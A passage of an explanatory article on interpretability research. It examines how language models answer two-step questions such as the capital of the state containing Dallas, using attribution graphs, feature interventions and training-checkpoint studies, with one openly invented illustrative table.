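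The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led it to continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

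This experiment comes close to the test for composition described earlier, because Lindsey and colleagues copied only the features they had grouped under California, not the "say Sacramento" features. The result still depends on how well those groups separate the state from its capital.

The same graph also contains a shortcut, which the blog post *claude thoughts* summarizes as a direct path from the Dallas features to "say Austin". The swap doesn't show how much this path normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the changes and could have overridden the path. They needed larger changes to replace Texas with places that aren't US states.

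Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published examples as successes. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a model can use both routes at once, but not how often models do so.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues explain that their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why. Suppose a Texas feature at the position of "Dallas" has strength 4, an attention head at "is" gives that position a weight of 0.5, and the rest of the connection multiplies the result by 1.5. The edge from the Texas feature to "say Austin" is then 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.0.

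If removing "capital" from the prompt lowered the head's weight on "Dallas" from 0.5 to 0.1, the edge would shrink from 3.0 to 0.6. So 2.4 of the 3.0 would depend on "capital". The graph would still assign all 3.0 to the Texas feature because it treats the weight as a constant.

A real example may be the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended.

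Kamath and colleagues later added the missing part by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They concede that the graphs were useless for many prompts without it. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also accounts for the competition between positions that softmax creates. It reports that the circuit for a different task, working out which person in a sentence receives something, changed with the structure of the prompt, so a graph for one wording of the Dallas question may not hold for another.

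### Dallas in small open models

Anyone can now make such graphs for a small model with the public library *circuit-tracer*, which computes and displays them and lets users change the strength of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the library and the website Neuronpedia, which hosts graphs for selected models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used the library with an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on a single GPU, keeping up to 8,192 features per graph. It studied computer code, so it shows that one GPU is enough for a model of this size, but it is not evidence that Gemma composes facts.

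Interpreting a circuit takes longer than computing it. An experienced person needs about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

*ADAG* (2026), which automatically groups and labels the parts of a graph, reports numerical results for the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It changed the strength of one group at a time and recorded the most likely next tokens.

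| Group changed | Most likely next token | Runners-up |
|---|---|---|
| "western state capitals" | Austin, 96.5% | Texas, 1.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1%; Atlanta, 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |

Changing the "Dallas Texas" group moved much of the probability to what look like other state capitals ("Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City"), similar to the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But this group combines the city with the state, so the result can't show that the model identified Texas before answering Austin. The last row is more suggestive, because without normal input from the features for capitals, the model named the state, as one would expect if it had completed only the first step. But it could also have named Texas simply because it associates Texas with Dallas.

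*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the graphs, and people who checked the other three found such features in two of them. For familiar capitals, the graph therefore nearly always includes the bridge entity. However, the questions weren't filtered for shortcuts, and finding the features doesn't show how much the answer depended on them.

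### When the model writes "Texas" first

A model can also write the bridge entity before it answers, as in "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of that state is Austin." The word "Texas" then enters the model at its first layer, so every layer is available for the second step. Back-patching and back attention are meant to have much the same effect inside the model.

On SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined the facts correctly in 92.8% of cases when it wrote out its steps, compared with 7.6% when it didn't. Yang and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes mainly from writing the bridge entity.

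A correct written step doesn't prove that the model used it, because the answer position can still attend to "Dallas". The way to find out is to replace "Texas" with "California" in the generated text and let the model continue. Changing the city as well, both in the question and in the model's restatement, allows a comparison of the two influences. The logits here are invented:

| City | Written state | Lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" |
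|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 8 |
| Dallas | California | −4 |
| Oakland | Texas | 4 |
| Oakland | California | −8 |

Changing the written state shifts the lead by 12, whichever city is in the text. Changing the city while keeping the written state shifts it by 4. So three quarters of the total shift of 16 depends on the written state. The rest comes from the city by some other route, which could be a direct link to Austin or a second computation of Texas that the model doesn't write out.

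Because "Dallas is in California" is false, a model may treat it as a mistake and answer "Austin" even if it normally relies on the written state. Using invented towns would avoid this conflict. The test also checks only the second step. To check the first, the experimenter can change the city before the model writes the state and see whether "Texas" changes too.

*tracing causal structure in llm generated text*, another LessWrong post prompted by the Dallas example, applied gradient attribution to text generated by Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graph resembled a chain of reasoning steps. The natural next experiment would be to replace the words with high influence scores.

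### How often small models compose

The best-controlled figure for a small model comes from OLMo 7B, because its training texts are public. Yang and colleagues checked that the first entity and the answer had never appeared together in any training sequence, then tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. In 110 cases, the model knew both single facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing. It answered the two-step question at some point in 13 of these, or 12%. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the combination.

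That rate is generous because a single success among many saved versions was enough to count, but it may be too low for questions about places if OLMo resembles the larger models. The untrained models in the back-attention study answered 6.5% to 11.5% of two-step questions correctly, though some of their failures must come from not knowing the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between knowing two facts and combining them. Small models probably combine facts fairly often when the question is about familiar states and countries, and rarely otherwise.

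How often the models use shortcuts is harder to estimate. The drop to a third in SOCRATES suggests that shortcuts and guesses account for much of the success on ordinary tests, but that figure is an average over models of all sizes. A model may also compose the answer to a question that allows a shortcut, as the Dallas graph shows.

Attention weights couldn't have shown whether the path through Texas or the direct path to Austin carried most of the influence in that graph, because both paths exist under the same fixed set of weights.

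Blocking attention doesn't separate correct answers from failures either. Biran and colleagues used attention knockout, projections onto the vocabulary and Patchscopes to look for signs that information had moved from the first entity to the answer position. In Llama 2 7B, at least one sign appeared in 86% of correct answers and 95% of failures. The criterion was looser for failures, where any change in the output counted, but a connection that appears this often in both groups can't indicate successful composition.

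Attention is somewhat more informative when the model writes the bridge entity, because "Texas" then has its own position. If every head at the answer position gave "Texas" zero weight, the answer position could not have read the state directly from there. If the weight were large, an experimenter would still have to replace the word to test whether the answer depends on it.
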